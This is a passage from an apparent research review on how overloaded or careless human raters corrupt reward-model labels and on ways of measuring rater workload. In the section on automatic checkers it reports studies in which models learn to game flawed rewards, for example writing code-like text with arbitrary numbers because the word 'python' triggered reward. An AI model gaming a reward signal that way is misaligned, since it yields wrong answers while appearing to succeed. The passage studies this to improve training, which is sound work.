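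The first stage ran in eight rounds and produced about one million pairs. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, then tested it on pairs that people had labelled. Where the reward model disagreed with people or was unsure, the researchers searched a large pool of unchecked pairs for similar ones. They retrieved eight if the reward model preferred the wrong answer, four if it preferred the right answer with a probability of 60%, and one if that probability was 90%. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt to guide them.

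The second stage was fully automated and covered tens of millions of pairs. The researchers kept the existing labels that matched the output of the best reward model from the first stage, and used language models to judge the rest. They also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to filter the data.

This arrangement avoids one problem with routing, because the AI's weak spots create more work for language models instead of leaving the remaining items to people. The human task is still not easy. Raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code they weren't sure was correct. They could also consult other AI models, but they were not allowed to leave the judgement to an AI.

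Liu and colleagues repeated one round in different ways to measure what the human work contributed. Filtering the new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score on a set of standard tests by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. The language models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those available for that comparison, so the gap may have narrowed.

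The benefit of human checking depended heavily on the support raters had. In a second comparison, the same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when they also had a task description and guidelines for that pair, both written by a language model, and 74.2 when they had the full set of rules and tools. The 0.4-point gain with the least support may not be real, because the researchers had found differences of up to 0.6 points between the three sets themselves. The 3.2-point gain with full support is much larger than those differences.

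That result fits the DeepMind finding that people judge better when they have material they can check. It also suggests that developers who want useful human labels may have to accept fewer per hour, because searching, running code and reading guidelines take time. The researchers didn't report how long each label took or whether accuracy changed over a shift. The same raters might do much worse under a five-minute limit, and any mistakes they made would become examples for the language models that labelled the rest.

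## Whether raters' errors cancel out or reach the trained model

The number of wrong labels a reward model can tolerate depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors increasingly cancel out as a developer combines more labels, but a systematic error, such as a bias towards longer answers, remains however many labels the developer collects. Overload could plausibly cause either kind, because a rater too tired to decide might click at random or fall back on a shortcut that other tired raters also use.

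### Three errors in numbers

Suppose careful raters choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap of 1.39 in A's favour. Now suppose raters sometimes click the wrong button, which reverses a share e of the labels at random. If p was the original share of labels for A, the new share is

e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.8 and a flip rate of e = 0.2, the share of labels favoring A falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. The score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher score, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. A developer can be equally sure that A is better by collecting nearly four times as many labels.

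A shared shortcut is more dangerous than random error. Suppose careful raters prefer A, the shorter answer, 80% of the time, but overloaded raters always pick the longer one. If overloaded raters make a share q of the ratings, A gets 0.8 × (1 − q) of the labels. Once q passes 37.5%, A gets less than half, so the reward model scores B higher, and collecting more labels only makes that mistake more certain. A much smaller share is enough when the two answers are close. If careful raters prefer A just 55% of the time, the order reverses when q is a little over 9%.

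A developer who measures only average accuracy might not be able to tell these two errors apart. Suppose the shorter answer is better in half of all pairs and the longer answer is better in the other half.

| Share of labels for the better answer | Pairs where the shorter is better | Pairs where the longer is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 68% | 68% | 68% |
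| Longer answer picked automatically in 40% of ratings | 48% | 88% | 68% |

The average is 68% either way. The random flips leave every pair in the right order, while the shortcut reverses half of them.

A bias in the ratings can also change the trained model even if it is too small to reverse any clear preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a pair of answers on which unstrained raters split evenly. If strain affects 20% of the ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of the answers, that answer's share rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the gap between the two answers' scores rises from 0 to 0.12.

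Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the difference. If training reaches its ideal end point, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by e^(0.12/β). Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At a β of 0.1, the odds would increase by a factor of about 3.3, so a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the favoured one 77% of the time afterwards. At a β of 1, the odds would increase by only 13%.

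The same multiplication applies to differences that raters judged correctly. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by about a million, so a lean of 0.12 cannot outweigh a clear preference. The lean matters when the answers are about equally good. If it favours the same style across thousands of such pairs, the model will use that style more often, even though no single label looks wrong.

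Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. They have no data on raters' strain, they chose the 20% and 15-point figures for illustration, and they don't give a value for β. They predict that strained raters will favour replies that immediately comfort a distressed user and postpone any redirection. This prediction is specific enough to test but could easily be false.

### Why five raters may be worth two or three

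If five raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all five are right on 24% of items, exactly four on 40% and exactly three on 26%. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time. The argument that redundancy protects the labels is based on this result.

Voting helped much less in *Human-AI Complementarity*. With about five ratings per sentence, accuracy rose only from 75.1% to 80.6%, or to 84.7% according to the figure in the appendix. The paper counted ties as "Inaccurate", which may have slightly lowered the majority's accuracy.

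Differences in difficulty are enough to produce this shortfall, even if the raters never influence one another. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on easy sentences, which make up 70% of the total, and 40% of the time on the hard ones. Each rater's overall accuracy is then 75%. Taking the majority vote of five raters raises accuracy on the easy sentences to 99% but lowers it on the hard ones to 32%, because when each rater is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. Overall, the majority is right 79% of the time, close to what the researchers measured. Other mixtures of easy and hard sentences would fit about as well.

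In this example, hiring more raters eventually makes the labels worse. With 101 raters per sentence, the majority would be right about 71% of the time, because it would get nearly all the easy sentences right and nearly all the hard ones wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a panel grows, its majority vote converges on the truth only if the causes its members share never make them less accurate than chance.

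Voting can therefore magnify the effect of overload. Suppose rested raters get 60% of the hard sentences right, and a tighter time limit lowers this to 40% without affecting the easy ones. Individual accuracy falls from 81% to 75%, while the accuracy of a five-person majority falls from 90% to 79%. The majority's accuracy falls more because voting reduces errors on the hard sentences when raters are rested but increases them under the tighter limit.

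Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with the design effect,

1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of raters per item and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise. In the example with a 75% average, ρ is 0.28. The design effect for five raters is 1 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.12, so they are worth about 2.4 independent raters. No panel with that correlation can be worth more than 1/0.28, or about 3.6. This number describes precision and doesn't predict whether the majority is right.

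Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to whole workplaces. They imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which they find are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the lean from 0.50 to 0.53 hard to notice, though no larger, because with 48 independent votes, chance alone typically moves an even split by about seven points.

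Researchers have measured these correlations for AI judges, which a developer might use instead of extra people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference answer. On one of the three datasets, the models' majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli's corresponding figures for people range from 4.0 to 5.8, so people shared fewer errors but were still far from independent.

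Difficulty explains less of the overlap among AI judges. Kohli found that how much people disagreed about each question accounted for only about 7% of the shortfall on that dataset. The models seem to share mistakes that people don't make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate on a set of comparisons, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a different kind of judge, so there is reason to keep people on a panel even when they are less accurate than the AI.

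### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

The arithmetic describes one pair at a time, but a real reward model has to generalise from many. Researchers test the effect of label errors by reversing some labels in an existing preference dataset and training on the result. None of the experiments below used labels from people known to be overloaded.

In an early example, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 13 AI annotators to imitate human raters and flipped 25% of their choices at random. With these variable labels, as with human labels, the answers got better and then worse as training pushed the reward score higher. The decline didn't appear with labels from one consistent AI annotator. People preferred the answers of the model trained on the variable labels to those of a fixed reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on the consistent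 annotator's labels and 44% for the model before either kind of training. The variable labels therefore produced no improvement. The difference between the two trained models can't be attributed entirely to the flips, because the 13 annotators also differed from the single one in other ways.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) has since reported the effect of random swaps on reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. The models were trained with labels reversed at several rates, up to half of the set. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at a swap rate of about 16% for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps and 4.5 points at 30%. These results roughly match the formula for random flips, under which a flip rate of 22% halves the gap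 if p is 0.8 but leaves the better answer ahead.

A developer who tracks only the reward model's accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal. Wu also tested whether the loss affects the answers a system gives. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. As the swap rate rose, the selected answers got worse, until at 50% they were no better than answers picked at random. Yet for every reward model, the top score kept rising as the number of available answers grew. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, which has flaws of its own.

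Random errors in the labels had a systematic effect on the reward model, whose scores became more correlated with answer length. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. When labels contain less information about quality, a reward model may rely more on whatever simple feature is easiest to learn. Overloaded raters who click at random could therefore produce a model that favours long answers, even if none of the raters do.

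The effect of errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the reward model's scores for the two answers were closest, and this nearly destroyed the signal. Reversing the 30% where the scores were furthest apart left it mostly intact. Raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. Tests that flip labels uniformly at random therefore probably underestimate the harm from raters' errors. Wu's test overestimates it, however, because it reversed every close pair, while a rater guessing at random would get about half of them right.

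In all these experiments, researchers also flipped labels in data that already contained errors. Wu puts the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39%. The 39% may include a lot of honest disagreement. If 15% of the original labels were wrong and researchers flipped another 20% at random, the total error rate would be 29% rather than 35%, because some flips would correct existing mistakes.

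Raters are unlikely to catch such errors by reviewing their own choices. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the screen presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't point out the swap in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

### Random errors against errors with a pattern

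Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic labelling errors. They trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. With the original labels, the model ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly. When they flipped 40% of the training labels at random, this fell to 57.0%. When they instead flipped labels based on answer length, so that the labels favoured shorter answers, it fell to 52.0%, barely better than chance.

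Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shifted the whole scale of graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", with almost no effect on the reward model's performance. Random labels did affect it, and its score on a standard test fell from 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random to 0.722 when three quarters were. Errors can teach a model to produce more of some feature only if they favour answers with that feature. A rater who becomes more reluctant to say "much better" late in a shift may therefore do little damage, while one who starts to trust confident answers may do a lot.

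Large datasets offer real protection from random error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a large AI model supply up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on them. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the model from its starting point. The same pattern held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out.

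Because of the logarithm, each extra comparison adds less than the one before. Going from 75,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 6%. If random error makes each label a quarter as informative, a developer with a very large dataset may therefore lose little. A developer with few labels loses more, and the formula suggests that they should also keep the model closer to its starting point. But these labels came from one AI model with independent noise added, so the result doesn't show what happens when raters share errors.

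Repeated training may undo some of this protection. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), standard DPO improved a model over several rounds when the labels were clean, raising its win rate from 58.2% to 63.9%. With noisy labels, the later versions got noticeably worse. Developers who collect new ratings for each version of a model could see a similar decline if the raters' working conditions never improve.

### How training can exploit a consistent error

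Some of the clearest evidence about systematic error comes from automatic checkers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic, using a program to reward correct answers, and built various errors into that program. Because they always knew the right answer, they could measure each error's effect. The table shows results for one model, OLMo3-7B, which got 16.2% of problems right before training.

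| Error in the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning. Consistently rejecting a format did even less harm, because the model learned to use another one. Consistently accepting wrong answers did far more harm. When "Certainly" triggered the reward, the model learned to begin its answers with that word and usually continued with sound reasoning. But once nearly every answer earned a reward, further training did little to improve the model. When "python" triggered the reward, the model learned to write something that looked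 like code and then give an arbitrary number.

The two words had different effects because they tended to appear in answers of different quality. Egashira and colleagues found that a frequent phrase did most harm when answers containing it were worse than average. Phrases that went with better answers made progress stall at a mediocre level. A rater's preference for long answers might have an effect more like that of "Certainly", since a longer answer often contains more useful information. A preference for confident answers could do more harm if the model is most confident when it is making something up.

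The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the researchers had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. It made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate. Similarly, a low error rate among raters on today's answers doesn't guarantee good training, because the model will produce more of whatever they wrongly reward.

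An occasional habit among raters can become a constant one in the reward, because RLHF puts a reward model between the raters and the trained model. If 53% of labels favour a style, the reward model learns a small bonus for it and can add that bonus every time the style appears. Raters' shortcuts might therefore affect the trained model even when raters are inconsistent. By contrast, when the checker rewarded "python" only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. The argument about raters is based on how reward models work, and Egashira and colleagues didn't test it.

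### Training methods that tolerate errors

Developers can change the training method to allow for bad labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for DPO that assumes a known rate of random flips, e:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the label as recorded − e × penalty for the label reversed] / (1 − 2e).

On average, this correction cancels out the flips. In the earlier example, 20% flips reduced A's share of the labels from 0.80 to 0.68. The correction gives (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6, which restores the share to 0.80. At a flip rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero, because the labels are then pure noise and contain no information about the original share.

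The correction fails if the errors come from a shortcut. Suppose raters automatically picked the longer answer in 40% of ratings, as in the table of averages, and the developer sees 68% accuracy and wrongly assumes 20% random flips. Where the shorter answer is better, the correction lowers the share of ratings choosing it from 0.48 to 0.47. Where the longer answer is better, the correction raises its share from 0.88 to 1.13. A share above 1 is impossible, and training on it would push the two answers' scores apart without limit. The correction would therefore strengthen the preference for length.

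*PORT* (2026) describes several methods that don't need a known flip rate, including using a reward model to filter out doubtful pairs and giving less weight to labels that look wrong. These methods also depend on how they identify doubtful labels. If a filter's reward model was trained on labels from raters who favour length, it may discard the labels of the few who chose a better, shorter answer. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, the reweighting method Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO once length-based flips reached 20%.

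Cho and colleagues' own method slightly perturbs the model during training and gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens sharply as a result, so it doesn't have to guess which labels are wrong. It did best under both kinds of error, but the errors still hurt its performance. In a separate test with a larger model, randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered its win rate on a standard benchmark from 35.7% to 27.8%. SimPO, which makes no special allowance for noise, lost about as much, falling from 32.1% to 25.1%.

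*PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most of these methods treat a label as either right or reversed, although some pairs contain no information about which answer is better. This is especially relevant to overloaded raters, since someone who has to choose between two long reports without time to read them may pick the better one, but the label still contains almost no information. The natural remedy is to give such labels little weight in training, which would be easier if raters could report that they were guessing.

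A small amount of trusted data may help more than a clever correction. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth training step, the models that had stalled mostly recovered. The "python" model still collapsed unless the perfect checker was used at every second step. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a few trusted examples to find the mistakes that a panel of judges shares. A developer could do the same for human raters by having experts judge a sample of their items without a time limit, then checking whether the raters' errors favour longer or more confident answers.

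## Ways to measure a rater's workload

A developer who knew which raters were overloaded could give them fewer items or give their labels less weight in training. Human-factors researchers, who study people working with machines, have spent about fifty years trying to measure workload in pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers. They ask people how hard the work felt, test how much spare attention they have, and record their eye, brain and heart activity. Labelling software can also record the time of every click. Each method detects some kinds of workload, but nobody seems to have shown that any of them can identify inaccurate reward labels.

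### The NASA Task Load Index

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of nurses using infusion pumps, calls it the most widely used questionnaire of its kind. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the pace felt), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means the person thinks they did badly.

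In the original version, people also choose, from each of the 15 possible pairs of these dimensions, the one that mattered more to their workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. Suppose a rater fills in the questionnaire after two hours of comparing research reports.

| Dimension | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
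| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 75 | 3 | 225 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 320 | 15 | 1,035 |

The weighted score is 1,035 / 15 = 69. The unweighted score is the plain average, 320 / 6, or about 53. Most of the difference comes from physical demand, which hardly matters in rating but still makes up a sixth of the unweighted score. A rater who gives physical demand a 5 can't have an unweighted score above about 84, even with 100 on everything else.

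The unweighted version is now much more common because it is quicker. *Neuroergonomics* reports that the two versions can give comparable results, and that unweighted scores rose step by step as 174 students solved harder versions of a puzzle. A developer can therefore use either version to track the same job over time, but shouldn't compare a weighted score from one project with an unweighted score from another.

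NASA-TLX scores have no predefined categories, according to *Usability of a Tablet-Based Cognitive Assessment Administered by Medical Assistants*, so a score of 69 doesn't mean that the rater is overloaded. A score is meaningful only when compared with others, ideally the same rater's on other days.

The questionnaire takes a little paid time, and it either interrupts a task or, if given at the end of a shift, relies on memory. In a US Army review, *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload*, Vogl, Hayes and colleagues (2020) describe some shorter alternatives. Air traffic controllers have used one called the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, in which a light flashes every two minutes and the controller rates their workload from 1 to 5. That would be far too often for a rater who spends ten minutes on each pair, but one question every few items might be tolerable. On the Crew Status Survey,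 aircrew report their peak workload as well as their average, which would suit raters who alternate between waiting for tasks and rushing through them.

NASA-TLX also leaves out hours worked and boredom, though it covers time pressure and mental demand. The low end of its frustration scale includes feeling "relaxed, and complacent", so a rater who is half asleep after two hundred similar pairs could get a misleadingly low score. Paid raters may also have reasons to misreport their workload. They may say the work is easy if they fear losing a project, or exhausting if they want a longer time limit.

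### NASA-TLX scores from AI raters

Researchers have begun to use the questionnaire with people who label data for AI systems, mostly to compare tools. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software of the same name for correcting a model's answers. The annotator fixes the first wrong word, and the model rewrites the rest of the answer. Three annotators worked on 21 prompts asking for image descriptions. They used onPanda for a third of the prompts, edited answers by hand for another third, and ranked four answers from best to worst for the rest. Their average unweighted workload scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, were 3.1 for onPanda, 5.4 for ranking and 6.8 for editing by hand. One annotator found ranking mentally taxing because it meant holding a very long context in mind.

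An AI judge compared the resulting answers in pairs. Answers made with onPanda, the least demanding tool, won 66.7% of their comparisons. Hand-edited answers won 54.8% and top-ranked answers won only 28.6%, although ranking was less demanding than editing by hand. These win rates are weak evidence about the annotators' judgement, because annotators can improve an answer by editing it, but when ranking they can only choose from what the model has already written. On 10 of the 21 prompts, none of the four answers was good enough to use. The study had only three annotators, and it did not test whether a person's workload score predicted the accuracy of their labels.

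Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate the behaviour of simulated robots. Each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks, and their workload averaged 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers took this as evidence that people can manage this kind of rating. The result is less informative about people who rate for a living under a quota. The researchers also did not compare the workload scores with the quality of each person's ratings.

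Higher workload can also come with more careful work. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), annotators judged answers to medical questions, either as a whole or sentence by sentence, and filled in a survey based on NASA-TLX. One annotator preferred judging sentence by sentence, even though it was more mentally demanding, because they felt they judged the answers better that way.

Studies that check AI raters' NASA-TLX scores against the accuracy of their labels are hard to find. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) come fairly close in *FARPLS*, although they measured reliability rather than accuracy and asked only one question about mental load. They had 42 people compare pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans. Half used a plain screen, and the others used one that pointed out unusual features of each video and suggested a break if they contradicted their earlier choices. When pairs came up a second time,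 people with the plain screen made the same choice 79% of the time, compared with 89% for the others.

Reported mental load barely differed, at 3.28 out of 7 for the plain screen and 3.00 for the helpful one, so tracking load alone would have missed the ten-point gap in reliability. But with 21 people in each group, only a difference of about one point or more in load would have been statistically significant, so the screens may have had a smaller effect that the study couldn't detect. The groups' confidence in their labels didn't differ significantly either.

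### Why workload and accuracy can part

People can often stay accurate by trying harder. Vogl and colleagues explain this with a model that Meister proposed in 1976 and de Waard later extended. As a task gets more demanding, people first put in more effort, so their workload rises while their performance holds. Once they can't try any harder, their performance falls, and eventually they fail however hard they try. De Waard added a stage for tasks that demand so little that people disengage. Their performance is poor then too, and even small demands can feel heavy.

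Suppose the answers on a project get longer every month. A rater's NASA-TLX score might climb from 45 to 55 to 65 before their accuracy starts to drop from 85%. Measuring workload would let the developer notice the strain before errors increased, rather than after the rater had spent months working close to their limit.

A rater's workload score can fall because the rater has given up. Vogl and colleagues note that an exam is less demanding for a student who is content with 75% than for one who wants 100%. Similarly, a rater who stops checking facts has made the job easier. Their workload score might fall from 75 to 50 while their labels get worse, and a manager could mistake the drop for evidence that a schedule change had worked.

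In *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, Yeh and Wickens (1984) reported three experiments on the mismatch between how well people perform and how much workload they report. They concluded that conditions that lead people to invest more effort improve performance but also raise reported workload. They also found that reported workload depends heavily on how many tasks people are doing at once. A rater who has to read, search the web and write comments may therefore report a heavy workload even if each task is manageable.

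NASA-TLX workload scores are only loosely related to performance. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) collects ten results from demanding tasks, such as watching for rare signals and driving in a simulator, with between 101 and 342 people in each. Higher overall scores went with significantly worse performance in only four of the ten. The strongest correlation was −0.35, so workload scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in performance in that result.

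The separate ratings were more informative than the total. In seven of the ten results, people who thought they had done badly had in fact done worse. In the three results from vigilance tests, people who reported more effort did better. The total adds effort and poor performance together, so it mixes a sign of good work with a sign of bad work. A developer who uses the questionnaire should therefore keep the six ratings separate.

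These correlations compare different people, who may use the scale differently. Matthews and colleagues think the connection may be stronger when researchers follow the same person over time, which is another reason to compare raters with themselves. Even across people, though, those who report higher workload are sometimes less accurate. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* reports a test with 30 people in which the 16 who reported higher workload understood the information on a screen less accurately than the other 14. That doesn't show that workload caused their errors, because people who are worse at a task are likely to find it harder.

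On some tasks, trying harder doesn't improve accuracy because the person lacks the information they need. Vogl and colleagues give the example of a blurry letter on an eye chart, which nobody can sharpen by concentrating. Similarly, a rater who has to judge whether a summary is faithful but can't open the original document might be just as accurate with little effort as with a lot.

The same workload score can therefore mean several things, depending on what happens to accuracy.

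| Reported workload | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | The rater is compensating with extra effort |
| Rises | Falls | The rater has run out of capacity |
| Falls | Falls | The rater has lowered their standards or given up |
| Falls | Steady | The items have become easier, or practice has helped |
| Steady | Falls | The items have moved beyond the rater's knowledge, or the rater hasn't noticed the errors |

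### Secondary tasks

Researchers can test how much capacity raters have left instead of asking them. They add a small second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and time the responses. If comparing two answers takes nearly all of a rater's attention, the key presses will slow down. A rater's average response time might rise from 0.4 seconds on easy pairs to 0.7 on hard ones while their labels stay just as accurate. Matthews and colleagues note that secondary tasks can detect strain while people still keep up their performance on the main task.

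The disadvantage is that the test adds work for raters who may already have too much. According to a theory by Wickens that Vogl and colleagues describe, the test interferes more with rating when both tasks use the same sense or the same kind of thinking. A tone should therefore disturb reading less than a pop-up message would, but for the same reason a test that uses a tone may be less sensitive to the strain of reading. The test also has trouble detecting overload in raters who have given up, since someone who is only skimming has plenty of attention left for the tone.

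For these reasons, secondary tasks suit an experiment with a few dozen raters better than daily production. An easier option is to ask raters directly about their spare capacity. On the Malvern Capacity Estimate, air traffic controllers rated how much more or less traffic they could have handled, from −100% to +100%. A labelling company could ask raters how many more pairs an hour they could have judged with the same care. Raters who suspect the answer will set their next quota may not answer candidly.

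### Eyes, brain and heart

Pupils tend to widen when people think hard. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes a study of older adults in which pupil responses correlated with NASA-TLX scores. It also describes an experiment with the video game Pong, in which players' pupils were widest at moderate difficulty. A smaller pupil could therefore mean a task is too easy or too hard. Pupils also shrink in bright light, so a change from a dark page to a white one could look like a drop in workload.

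For raters, tracking where they look may be more useful. An eye tracker can show that a rater never reached the end of answer B, or chose an answer without glancing at its sources. It can't show whether they understood what they looked at, and it needs a suitable camera and regular calibration.

Brain measurements have the same problem as pupil measurements. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy uses light shone through the forehead to estimate the oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain. Bracken, Endsley and colleagues (2020) report in *Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance* that blood flow there increases with workload, then decreases when a task becomes too difficult and people disengage. A low reading could therefore mean that a rater is coping easily or has stopped trying.

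Other sensors record the brain's electrical activity or the heartbeat. Researchers often treat a very regular heartbeat as a sign of high workload, but Matthews and colleagues cite some experiments in which harder tasks made the heartbeat more regular and others in which they made it less regular. In one of their own studies, measurements from five kinds of sensor were largely unrelated to one another and to the workload people reported. Two companies could therefore measure the same raters with different sensors and reach opposite conclusions about who was overloaded.

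Body sensors work continuously, don't interrupt the rater, and may detect extra effort before performance drops. The US Army wants to use them to follow pilots' workload in flight, where a lapse can be fatal. They are much harder to justify for thousands of people at home, where they would be checking labels that cost about a dollar each and would give employers intimate data about their workers' bodies. A small laboratory study would be a more sensible use, for example to find out whether a cheap questionnaire detects the same changes.

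### Response time

A rater's decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person comparing answers A and B gathers evidence gradually. The running total drifts towards the better answer, with random variation, and the person chooses when it reaches a barrier at +a (for A) or −a (for B). A cautious person has a higher barrier and waits for more evidence.

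Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version in which the speed of the drift equals r, the gap between the two answers' scores. It gives these formulas:

P(choosing the better answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r.

Here tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With a barrier of 0.5, the first formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula. The table applies both formulas to four situations, with time in arbitrary units. The last row adds an assumption that is not in the paper, that tiredness halves the speed at which evidence builds up.

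| Situation | Drift | Barrier | Average time | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, careful rater | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Close pair, careful rater | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Close pair, hurried rater | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 67% |
| Close pair, tired rater | 0.25 | 1 | 0.98 | 62% |

The careful rater judging a clear pair and the hurried rater judging a close pair take the same time on average, but the careful rater is nearly always right and the hurried rater is wrong a third of the time. A fast answer may therefore mean an easy item or an inattentive rater. The tired rater is slower and less accurate than the careful one, so speed alone doesn't show which labels are worse. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know how difficult the item was, for instance from how long other raters took and whether they agreed.

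The formulas also leave out the time a person needs to take in the options. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this time as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. When reading a pair of long answers takes several minutes, a few seconds of hesitation over the choice would be very hard to detect in the total time.

Sawarni and colleagues wanted to build better reward models rather than measure workload. Their idea is that response times can still be informative when choices no longer are. With a barrier of 1, raising the gap from 2 to 3 changes the chance of choosing the better answer only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but it shortens the average decision from 0.48 to 0.33. They proved that, for a simple class of reward models, using response times as well as choices greatly reduces the error when gaps are large. However, they simulated every response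 time in their experiments with the drift-diffusion model, even when they used an existing dataset of AI-generated images, so the results show that the method works if people decide the way the model assumes.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared about 10,000 pairs of AI answers, with four people judging each pair. They assumed that a quicker choice meant a stronger preference, but compared times only within the same person and between texts of similar length. They then trained a reward model to score the two answers further apart when the choice had been quicker.

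The resulting model predicted 72.4% of the preferences in a test set. When the researchers replaced the real order of the times with a random one, it predicted 72.2%, so the times added almost nothing. The training method seems sound, because in simulations where times did reflect the strength of preferences, it matched standard training with 61–83% as much data. When the researchers used agreement among the four raters instead of time, the reward model scored three points higher than standard training on a separate benchmark.

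The timer may have caused this result, because it kept running while people answered further questions about each pair and explained their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest repeating the test with simpler labelling tasks. But many commercial projects also ask raters for comments and several scores, so their timers would have the same flaw. If response time can't show how strongly a rater preferred an answer, it is unlikely to show by itself whether the rater was overloaded.

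### Patterns in work logs

Labelling software can record much more than the time of the final choice. onPanda logs the type, time and content of each correction, and the company that built it has used it for about 132,000 work sessions. Yang and colleagues designed these records to produce training data, but similar logs could help measure workload with almost no extra effort.

Logs are most useful for measuring what the job demands. They can record how many items a rater handled in an hour, how long the texts were, what the time limit was and when the rater last took a break. A developer can use these records to work out whether a rater had time to read both answers, without knowing how the rater felt.

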